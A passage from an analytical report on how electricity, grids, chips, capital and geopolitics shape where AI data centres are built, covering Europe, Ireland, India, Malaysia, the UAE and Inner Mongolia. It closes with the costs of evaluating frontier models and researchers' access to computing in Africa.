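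One group plans to spread its gigafactory over several countries. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda have chosen sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and are looking for another in Sweden. Splitting the gigafactory reduces the power each site needs, but the rules limit this benefit by requiring at least one site to eventually have 75,000 chips, though the others can be much smaller.

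The sites now seem likely to open later than planned. The original plan was to choose winners by early 2027 and start construction that year, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. If the EU signs Lot 1 contracts in June 2027 and a consortium takes the full 18 months, its site will open in December 2028, about half a year after the target.

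### Who would use European gigafactories

The programme's stated aim is sovereign compute. The lead company in each consortium must be under European control, the site must be in the EU, and the operator must keep its own data there. Each gigafactory should run on European software by its fourth year of operation. The chips will mostly be American, at least at first, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

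The main customers could also be American. The specifications let hyperscalers act as anchor customers and control the capacity they rent without meeting all of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to be those whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. EAIF wanted European companies and researchers to have priority, and any use by others to require prior approval. The EU adopted a weaker rule, under which operators must screen all users but need public approval only for foreign customers who raise security or strategic concerns.

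Renting to hyperscalers wouldn't necessarily defeat the programme's purpose, because a European government would still have legal authority over the building and public bodies would have a guaranteed share of the computing. But a European developer who needs computing quickly can't use capacity that Microsoft or Google has rented for several years. When a public body wants to train a big model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide a large undivided block of chips.

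### Ireland's connection rules

Ireland is the clearest European case of a grid that limits data centres directly. For several years the grid operator, EirGrid, has accepted almost no new data centres around Dublin, where most of the existing ones are. Ireland's data centres used about 7 TWh in 2024, an average of 0.8 GW. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run many of the largest sites and use them to serve customers across Europe, so this computing mainly meets foreign demand.

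In December 2025, the Irish energy regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centres connect to the grid if they provide their own supply. A large new site must have generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity it requests and is available to the electricity market. Within about six years, at least 80% of the electricity it uses must come from new renewable projects in Ireland. Network companies also consider whether the local grid has room.

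A company connecting a 100 MW site would need 100 MW of generators or batteries. If the site ran at full load all year, the company would also have to match about 700 GWh with new renewable power, which would take roughly 270 MW of wind turbines producing 30% of their maximum on average. At an assumed $2 million per megawatt, a gas plant of the required size would cost $200 million, or about 7% of the price of an AI data centre. A hyperscaler could afford the gas plant, but it would also need to obtain turbines and a gas connection.

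The policy therefore replaces a near-ban in the most crowded area with a substantial cost of entry, which a university or small company would find much harder to afford. However, Ireland is one of 18 states that have signed up to buy gigafactory computing together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. States that host no gigafactory can also buy time on one, so Irish researchers could use chips in a country with more spare power.

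### India

India has a much larger electricity system, with peak demand of about 250 GW, so a 1 GW campus would add only 0.4%. But India's data centres had a combined capacity of only about 1.5 GW in late 2025, mostly for ordinary cloud services and storage.

Three of the biggest announced projects would add about 5 GW:

| Project | Owner | Announced | Expected main customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
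| Visakhapatnam | Google, with AdaniConneX and Airtel | About 1 GW | Google |
| Jamnagar | Reliance | Up to 3 GW | Reliance and its partners |
| HyperVault | Tata Consultancy Services | 1 GW | OpenAI |

Contracts cover much less capacity. OpenAI's initial agreement with Tata, announced in February 2026, was for 100 MW, with the full gigawatt as a possible later stage. That month, Reliance said it expected to open the first 120 MW at Jamnagar in the second half of the year. Google plans to spend $15 billion over the five years to 2030, so its gigawatt will also be added gradually.

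Google and OpenAI want their projects to serve their own users, many of them Indian, while Reliance presents its campus as a way to make India less dependent on foreign computing. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, pursues sovereignty more directly by subsidising Indian researchers and start-ups that rent chips from private providers. By late 2025 those providers had offered about 38,000 GPUs. These would draw about 65 MW at 1,700 watts each, little more than 1% of the power announced for the three large projects.

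India generates enough electricity, but it doesn't build power lines fast enough. It added 8,830 circuit-kilometres of line in the year to March 2025, 42% below its target. Solar farms in Rajasthan have had to cut their output because the lines were full. A data centre next to one of these farms might have plenty of power at midday but would need batteries or another supply at night. Cities such as Mumbai can't use the surplus until the lines are ready.

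A 100 MW site in Mumbai took six years, far longer than the 39 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for an Indian site that waits for the grid. One project isn't enough to establish a national average, and the cause of the long timeline is unclear, since builders often add one hall at a time as customers sign up. But Mumbai is India's main data centre market, so this suggests that demand alone doesn't guarantee a fast project.

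Power cuts are a less serious obstacle to AI data centres in India than missing lines. According to the Indian government, towns and cities receive power for 23.4 hours a day on average, which leaves about 219 hours a year without it. If a 100 MW site had outages this long, diesel to cover them would cost about $9 million a year at the price assumed earlier.

Prasanna (2026) argues in *Grids Will Decide the Global South's AI Future* that affordable, reliable and clean electricity is the central constraint on AI in developing countries, but she also gives weight to permits, skilled workers and clear rules. She notes that Google's Visakhapatnam project combines data centres with undersea cables, renewable power and grid upgrades. A company with Google's money can pay to improve a weak grid if the authorities let it build.

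### Malaysia

In Malaysia, demand from data centres may become large enough to strain the whole electricity system. *AI Deepens the Global North-South Energy Gap*, by Daiss, cites a projection from a study by Fulcrum, a Singaporean research publication, that data centres will use more than 5,000 MW by 2035. Daiss describes this as 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's present capacity, or 11.1% of its projected capacity in 2035.

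The two percentages are inconsistent. If 5,000 MW were 40% of the peninsula's present capacity and 11.1% of its 2035 capacity, the total would have to grow from 12,500 MW to 45,000 MW in about ten years. The peninsula actually has about 27,000 MW, so 5,000 MW is closer to 19%. The 40% may have come from the roughly 11,000 MW of supply that developers had applied for, which is 41% of 27,000 MW.

This mix-up matters because many applications never lead to a working data centre. By early 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had signed agreements to supply data centres with nearly 6,000 MW, but those centres were drawing only several hundred. Much of this gap is normal, since filling a new site with servers can take years. But anyone who used applications to measure Malaysia's computing would have overstated it more than tenfold.

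Malaysia attracted $43.6 billion of investment in data centres over five years, according to Daiss. At Epoch AI's estimated price, that would pay for about 1,500 MW of AI data centres, so 5,000 MW of AI computing would need far more money than investors have committed.

Most of the demand is foreign. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, and many developers moved to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, where land and power were easier to get. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, became one of the largest customers there, and Google, Microsoft and Oracle have also invested in Malaysia. American export controls probably added to the demand, because Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia that they could not import into China.

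A smaller part of Malaysia's data centre capacity is meant to give the country its own AI. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, runs an AI data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips and has developed ILMU, a language model for Malay speakers. If foreign customers left, Malaysia would keep the buildings and power lines, but any that owned their chips could take them away.

The authorities have begun to ration power and water. In 2024, a committee in Johor rejected nearly 30% of data centre applications within a few months, and in late 2025 the state stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. A new national tariff raised electricity prices for data centres by an estimated 10–14% from July 2025. Based on the American model's figures, this increase equals at most 0.7% of a site's revenue, so a refusal or a long wait for a connection would discourage a developer far more.

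Residents have reason to want stricter terms. Wendy Tang of the Green Building Index, which certifies buildings in Malaysia, argues that citizens' energy and water needs should come first and that data centres shouldn't receive subsidies. Daiss also warns that new data centres in Southeast Asia will rely heavily on coal and gas. Singapore's pause shows that a local limit may do little to reduce total demand, since much of the demand moved a few kilometres to Malaysia, where the grid was less constrained.

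## Reports on projects where power is ample: the UAE and Inner Mongolia

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia both have plenty of electricity for new data centres. Abu Dhabi has gas, strong sunshine and a nuclear plant, and Inner Mongolia has coal and wind. Their governments also want AI computing and can help pay for it. If power were the main obstacle to hosting frontier AI, very large sites should have appeared early in places like these.

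### The planned campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States and part of a new technology agreement between the two governments. Its planned capacity is nearly five times the IT power of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. G42, which also planned the stalled campus at Olkaria in Kenya, leads the project.

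The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. According to Baxtel, a data centre directory, G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. If so, an American developer would run its models on hardware owned by an Emirati company.

On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI counted none of the campus as running. It estimated that the first two buildings, totalling 200 MW, would open around 1 December and that the full gigawatt would be ready in January 2028. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so it based the December date partly on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which is more than a year late. If the two buildings opened on time, they took about 18 months from land clearing. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months to start its first 147 MW.

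*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, which implies national demand of about 20 GW. The plan is to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, has a capacity of 5.6 GW, but it already supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. Masdar, a state-owned energy company, is building solar farms with enough batteries to deliver 1 GW day and night. The UAE can probably supply the first gigawatt easily, since it is only 5% of demand, but the full 5 GW would require a lot of new generation.

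### American conditions on chips

The UAE needs American permission to import advanced Nvidia chips. In return for access, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

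Epoch AI cites reported agreements that let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 state-of-the-art Nvidia chips a year. The first 200 MW of the UAE project would power the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this would take about 100,000 of them, a full year's allowance.

The other 800 MW would hold 1.77 million more H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026 imply that the average Nvidia chip is worth about 3.9 H100-equivalents, so the remaining buildings would need about 450,000 chips. That is four and a half years' allowance, but Epoch AI projects that the buildings will be full in little over a year. Faster chips would reduce the number needed, and American companies may have separate approvals. But unless the allowance rises, it could easily delay the site for longer than the electricity supply does.

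The UAE also has money to offer. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round for the company. Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion according to Reuters and $37.9 billion according to Epoch AI. It is therefore hard to tell how much of OpenAI's interest in Abu Dhabi is due to electricity. GovAI's comparison found that energy is cheaper in the United States, which suggests that capital matters a good deal.

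### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted.

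Four people told Reuters that the UAE is now likely to spread the rest of the campus over several sites, while the first phase continues with extra protection. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north. G42 says work is going as planned and that it continually reviews the project's details. Reuters could not establish whether the changes would raise costs or delay construction.

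Spreading out the campus shouldn't prevent OpenAI from training large models there. The sites would be at most a few hundred kilometres apart, much closer than those in Epoch AI's sketch of a 10 GW training run across the eastern United States. But every site would need its own grid connection, backup equipment and protection from attack.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled how the war could affect the value of a 100 MW data centre in the UAE. Without the war, they estimate that it would be worth 3.5% more than an identical one in the United States.

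| | Short war | Prolonged war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computer equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of the initial investment | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Most of the loss in a short war comes from the delay, since a six-month delay lowers the value of an American site by about 3.5% in the same model. In the prolonged war, the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries. If the war delays construction by a year and a half but changes nothing else, the UAE falls only to fourth, so insurance and construction costs could matter more than another six months of delay.

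These scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that Gulf war insurance rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring a $2.9 billion site in full would cost $145 million a year, more than twice its electricity bill at American prices. Even the prolonged scenario includes only $29 million a year, though prices may have fallen since the estimate and an owner might insure only part of the site. The model also leaves out the possibility that a missile destroys the chips or that customers move their work to a safer country.

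### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data centre campus in Horinger, a district near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI by Cottier and Bye (2026), uses satellite images to identify the buildings that could house AI chips and estimate their power. The northern zone has so few cooling towers that it probably holds ordinary servers. Four other buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

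Three of the four buildings seem to be working. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured "ghosts" around the fans indicate that they were turning. Huawei had completed the fourth building by September, and Cottier and Bye expect it to open in December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that only about 76% of the rack space is in use, the reported figure for the surrounding development zone. This reduces the total to 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three working ones.

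Satellite images can't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye estimated when each building opened and assumed that Huawei filled it with chips it had sold about four months earlier. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI reduced its central estimate from 89,000 in early November, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

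Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee (3% to 13% across the confidence interval), the world's largest AI data centre by that measure. The table compares the two sites with the first part of Stargate UAE, using figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and its pages on the other two.

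| | Horinger | Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Running | Due December 2026 | Running |
| IT power | 170 MW | 200 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 253,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 480 | 1,270 | 1,180 |
| Likely owner of the chips | Huawei | G42 | SpaceX's AI business |

### Why the same power yields less computing in China

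Colossus 2 has nearly 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger because it has 5.6 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. The difference in computing per megawatt comes from the chips. Each Huawei 910C at Horinger has 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, compared with about 2.5 times for each Nvidia chip at Colossus 2. The table's figures imply that each chip, including its share of the server and networking, draws about 1.5 kW at Horinger and 2.1 kW at Colossus 2. The Huawei chip therefore does about 30% as much computing as the Nvidia chip for about 70% of the power.

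Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) similarly found, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that a Huawei system of 384 910Cs needs 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system to do the same computing. In practice the gap may be wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of the chips' capacity unused. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

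American export controls are a major reason for the efficiency gap. They restrict sales to China of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best large-scale process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese company TSMC will fit 224 million for Nvidia's next chips. More transistors allow a chip to do more calculations at once. China might not have matched TSMC even without the controls, but Huawei could have ordered its chips from TSMC, and Chinese developers could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

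Horinger uses less power partly because chips are scarce. Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. It has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Chinese factories make too little to replace it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year and less than Colossus 2 contains.

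China could easily power many more chips. At Horinger's efficiency, running Huawei's entire output for 2026 would take about 1.8 GW of IT power, or 0.15% of China's average electricity load. Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take about 2.3 GW and nearly 1.5 million chips. China could supply that power, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 910Cs in total by the end of March 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States relaxed its export controls and sold China three million H200s, an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, enough for some of the world's largest AI data centres. The author opposes such sales and so has a reason to emphasise their effect, but they would clearly be large compared with Huawei's output.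 At 1,700 watts each, the chips would draw about 5 GW, only 0.4% of China's average load, so electricity would limit China's AI computing much less than the number of chips does now.

### Moving China's computing west

China's government has encouraged companies to build data centres in the energy-rich west and north since 2022, under a policy called "East Data, West Compute". Most users live near the east coast, where land and power are scarcer. Inner Mongolia is one of eight regions the government chose as national computing hubs. It is only about 400 kilometres from Beijing, which adds roughly 4 milliseconds to a round trip, so data centres there can even run inference for users in the capital.

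The policy has produced many buildings, but their number is a poor guide to AI capacity. China had 633 large or very large data centres by 2023, but Horinger's northern zone, for instance, has new buildings and little sign of AI chips. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the policy's 2025 target as 300 exaflops of national computing capacity, or 300 billion billion calculations a second. This target counts general-purpose computing at a standard precision, so it does not convert neatly into H100-equivalents.

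There is little evidence on how much the data centres are used. The 76% occupancy around Horinger suggests that servers fill most of the racks, but it doesn't measure how much of their computing capacity is in use. In 2025, officials were planning a national market for surplus computing, because many data centres were reportedly using only 20–30% of their capacity. Poor planning and a lack of local customers can leave old or badly connected servers idle while AI developers are short of good chips.

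Companies are still building large AI facilities in Inner Mongolia. Envision, a Chinese energy company, has completed what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility in Ulaanqab, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, says that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in the region. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the cluster would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Horinger has now. It would use half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

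These projects suggest that electricity influences where Chinese companies build. Developers face the same export controls and can buy the same chips in Shanghai and Inner Mongolia, so chip supply can't explain why they choose one over the other. Government pressure may partly explain the choice, but the main reason for that pressure is cheap and plentiful power.

Chinese companies can still train large models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food delivery and technology company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, they would equal 38,000 H100s, fewer than half of Horinger's total. Weaker chips make training slower and more expensive, but China has the power to run them and engineers who can work around some of their faults.

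Horinger is unlikely to catch up with Colossus 2 soon. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW in early 2028. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, so the gap would hardly narrow even if Colossus 2 then stopped growing for a year.

### What energy-rich developing countries can offer

Governments with spare hydroelectric, geothermal or gas power may hope to exchange it for access to AI computing. The UAE obtained chips that China can't buy, but it accepted American conditions and brought a lot of capital. China has ample power and capital but far less computing than its electricity could support. A poor country with spare power has much less money than either and would need to import the chips.

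Tamsi, the hypothetical country with 500 MW of spare hydroelectric power, would have 400 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25. That could run about 470,000 H100-equivalents with the chips used at Colossus 2, or 190,000 with those at Horinger, so Nvidia's chips would clearly be preferable. A second supplier would still help Tamsi negotiate, but Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put foreign sales on hold. American rules vary by country, and Tamsi might face fewer restrictions than the UAE did. It would still depend mainly on American suppliers, and Washington could change the terms later.

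Selling the electricity at 7.5 cents per kWh would bring in about $330 million a year. That is a lot for a poor country, but it is less than 3% of the roughly $12 billion a year that a 500 MW site would initially earn on the Carnegie figures. Tamsi therefore couldn't demand much of the computing in return for cheap power alone.

Tamsi would have more to bargain with if it could provide power sooner than other countries. In the Carnegie model, opening a year earlier adds $543 million to the value of a 100 MW site, or about $2.7 billion for 500 MW. Since a 5% loss of revenue reduces a site's value by about 8.5%, the company could give up roughly 3% of the site's computing capacity and still break even. That share would give Tamsi about 14,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the capacity of Europe's JUPITER supercomputer and a large resource for its universities and public agencies.

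This estimate assumes that investors accept the same 6% return in Tamsi as in Texas. If they demanded 12%, financing would cost an extra $123 million a year for each 100 MW, or about $615 million for the whole site, which would cancel the advantage of opening a year early within about five years. Tamsi would then have little left to offer in a deal unless a development bank or another government guaranteed the investment. The UAE can avoid much of this problem by using its own money.

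## Surveys and cost data on who can evaluate frontier models

Testing a frontier model takes far less computing power than the 14,000 H100-equivalents that Tamsi might bargain for. Some tests need only a laptop, and many others need only one server with eight GPUs. A lack of money or of the developer's permission therefore probably excludes more evaluators than poor electricity supply does.

### Four kinds of evaluation

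The simplest way to test a model is to send it questions over the internet and mark the answers. The model runs on chips belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, and the evaluator pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Most such tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has about 14,000 questions. At Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours per reply, answering them all would take about 8.4 kWh, and none of that electricity would come from the evaluator's own grid. A model that reasons at length would use much more. If each question and answer takes 5 kilobytes, the whole test transfers 70 megabytes, which a mobile connection can handle.

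Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run these "open-weight" models on their own or rented chips. Evaluators can examine such a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat a test on the same version years later. Memory largely determines how many GPUs they need. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need two such servers, or one if compressed to half a byte per parameter.

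In an agent test, the model works through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The task may take hundreds of steps, so the token bill can be large, and the evaluator also has to provide computers for the agent. Runs can last for hours, but those on rented cloud machines continue during a local power cut.

A developer can also let outsiders examine its unreleased models, training records and internal risk reports, or interview its staff. Evaluators with this access can investigate questions that nobody can settle without it, such as whether the company's public account of its models matches its internal data.

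| Evaluation | Power at the evaluator's site | Computing | Typical cost | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to a hosted model | 50 W for a laptop and router | The provider's chips | From a few dollars to about $10,000 per model | An account |
| Tests of an open-weight model | 10–18 kW for an owned server, 50 W if rented | Often eight GPUs | About $20 an hour to rent eight H100s | The model's licence |
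| Long agent tests | 50 W | The provider's chips, rented machines and sometimes a GPU | From a few dollars to about $10,000 per agent | An account |
| Internal access | An office supply | Mostly the developer's | Mainly salaries | An agreement with the developer |

### Power and rent for one server

The eight-H100 server from the earlier estimates draws up to 10.2 kW (1.28 kW per GPU), or about 18 kW in a hot computer room. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, assumes a rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour. At that price, renting the server would cost $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month. Its electricity costs 77 cents an hour at the American price of 7.5 cents per kWh, and about $3.70 an hour in the hot room at 20 cents per kWh.

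Buying a server takes much more money upfront. Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000 each, according to *Bridging the new digital divide*, a report from the mobile phone industry association GSMA, so eight could cost $320,000. A year's electricity in the hot room would add about $32,000. If the power failed for 60 hours a month, the higher of the two averages for firms in sub-Saharan Africa, a generator would have to supply 1.1 MWh. The diesel would cost about $450 a month at the price assumed earlier, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

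Evaluation uses very little electricity compared with training. HELM, a large suite of language tests that Stanford University released in 2022, took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours per open model. Eight GPUs could finish that in three days to three weeks. Even if every GPU drew as much power as an H100 in the hot room, 4,200 GPU-hours would take less than 10 MWh. A 100 MW training run that lasts 100 days uses 240,000 MWh, or about 25,000 times as much.

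### What benchmarks and agent tests cost

The Hugging Face article compiled the cost of evaluating one model or agent on various benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | A hosted model answers questions in 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | An agent tries to fix 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | An agent answers questions with the help of tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
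| RE-Bench | An agent attempts seven AI research tasks | $140–$840 for GPUs alone |
| MLE-Bench | An agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | An agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Electricity is a small part of the cost of these evaluations. One pass of RE-Bench takes at most 336 H100-hours. At 1,700 watts per GPU, that is about 570 kWh, which costs $43 at the American price. Most of the cost of PaperBench is for tokens, including about $1,300 for another model to grade the work. Because many groups couldn't afford the full version, OpenAI made one that costs less than half as much.

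The ranges are wide partly because token prices differ between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public leaderboard, HAL, that runs agents on nine benchmarks and records the cost. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

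HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models, an average of roughly $4,400 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 for one agent on eight HAL benchmarks. A few expensive models probably account for much of the difference.

These tests are still expensive with newer models. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software benchmark with images cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents respond to a replay of world events, cost about $50 per run with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, both Chinese models. Grading the answers cost up to $50 more, and the test also needed one A100 or H100 GPU to search for information. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used subscriptions at about $220 a month each, because paying by the token might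 have cost ten times as much.

Published costs can also be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reconstructed the cost of one 50-task run as $41.76, compared with a published figure of $489.29. The difference came from how cached text was accounted for. This is text the model has recently processed, and providers usually charge less for it. An evaluator who budgeted from the published figure might have given up on a test they could afford.

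A single run often gives too uncertain a result to be useful, however. For an agent that succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many tasks and costs about four times as much. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* examined agents whose accuracy seemed to rise with their price. In 27 of 35 comparisons between one such agent and the next more expensive one, the data were too weak to establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

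Evaluators also need to repeat tests to find out how reliable an agent is. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running all of HAL's tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer benchmarks 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same rankings, but they have cut it only two- to 3.5-fold for agent tests.

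These sums are small for a government that can afford a data centre. Even $320,000 is about 0.01% of the price of a 100 MW AI site. Individuals and universities in poor countries would find them much harder to afford. GSMA notes that computing costs about the same everywhere but far more relative to African incomes. Kenya's annual GDP per person is roughly $2,000, so a median agent evaluation, at $800, costs 40% of a year's GDP per person, and PaperBench costs nearly five years' worth.

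### The claim that only 5% of African AI talent has enough computing

Much of the older evidence on unequal access to computing concerns researchers who develop large models. In 2021, industry's models had 29 times as many parameters as academic ones, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive research. They warned that this could reduce outside scrutiny of influential models, and recommended providing public computing and letting outsiders test companies' systems. Their concern still applies to research that requires training models, but a university can test a hosted model without owning a cluster comparable to the company's.

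The best-known figure for Africa is that 5% of its AI talent has the computing it needs. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), published on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Tsado and Lee analysed data on computing use among 11,000 members of Zindi, a network of African data scientists that Lee founded, but nobody asked the members what they needed.

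About 1% of the members, or 110 people, had GPUs at their workplace. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, usually with free credits or venture capital. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which offers limited free GPU time. Few members seem to have had much computing power, but some of the 95% may have been students whose projects didn't need more. Members of one network may differ from AI practitioners elsewhere in Africa. Tsado and Lee were also campaigning for investment in African computing.

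Other organisations have since changed the wording. The World Economic Forum writes that 5% of "AI innovators" have "reliable access to advanced compute", and treats this as a sign of unmet demand rather than a lack of interest, but usage data can't distinguish between the two. The data also can't show that 95% of members can't evaluate AI, since many tests need only a laptop and an internet connection.

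Most of the members who paid for cloud GPUs could afford about $1,000 a month. Tsado and Lee calculate that this buys roughly two hours a day on an older A100, which implies a price of about $17 an hour. The Hugging Face article assumes $2.50 per H100-hour, and at that price $1,000 would buy 400 hours. Tsado and Lee may have used the price of a machine with several GPUs. The same monthly budget would instead pay for the tokens in one median agent evaluation on HAL.

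### Cloud credits and shared clusters

Donors usually try to close the gap with cloud credits. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered places to 20 established African AI ventures and 100 early-stage ones, with credits, training and technical advice planned for October 2025 to March 2026. The number of places is a weak measure of what a programme delivers, because recipients may get few GPU-hours or leave their credits unused.

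Tsado and Lee describe two problems with earlier schemes. African researchers rarely got the newest GPUs and often had to wait until American users had finished work. Some American programmes gave credits to people who didn't use them, while leading researchers used up theirs in a few months. Remote computing also gives local engineers no practice in running a cluster.

Tsado and Lee prefer to put GPUs in African countries and subsidise their use. They estimate that $1 million could give ten start-ups five hours a day each on a cloud A100 for two years, or 15 start-ups ten hours a day each on local chips for at least five years. The totals are about 36,500 hours in the cloud and 274,000 hours over five years on local chips. But the comparison depends heavily on cloud prices. At $2.50 an hour, $1 million would buy 400,000 GPU-hours in the cloud, more than their five-year estimate for local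 chips.

UNDP is setting up shared GPU sites for start-ups and universities. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* says these "compute nodes" will use renewable energy when it is available. India's subsidy programme is much further along and offers 38,000 GPUs, though that number doesn't show how many researchers use them.

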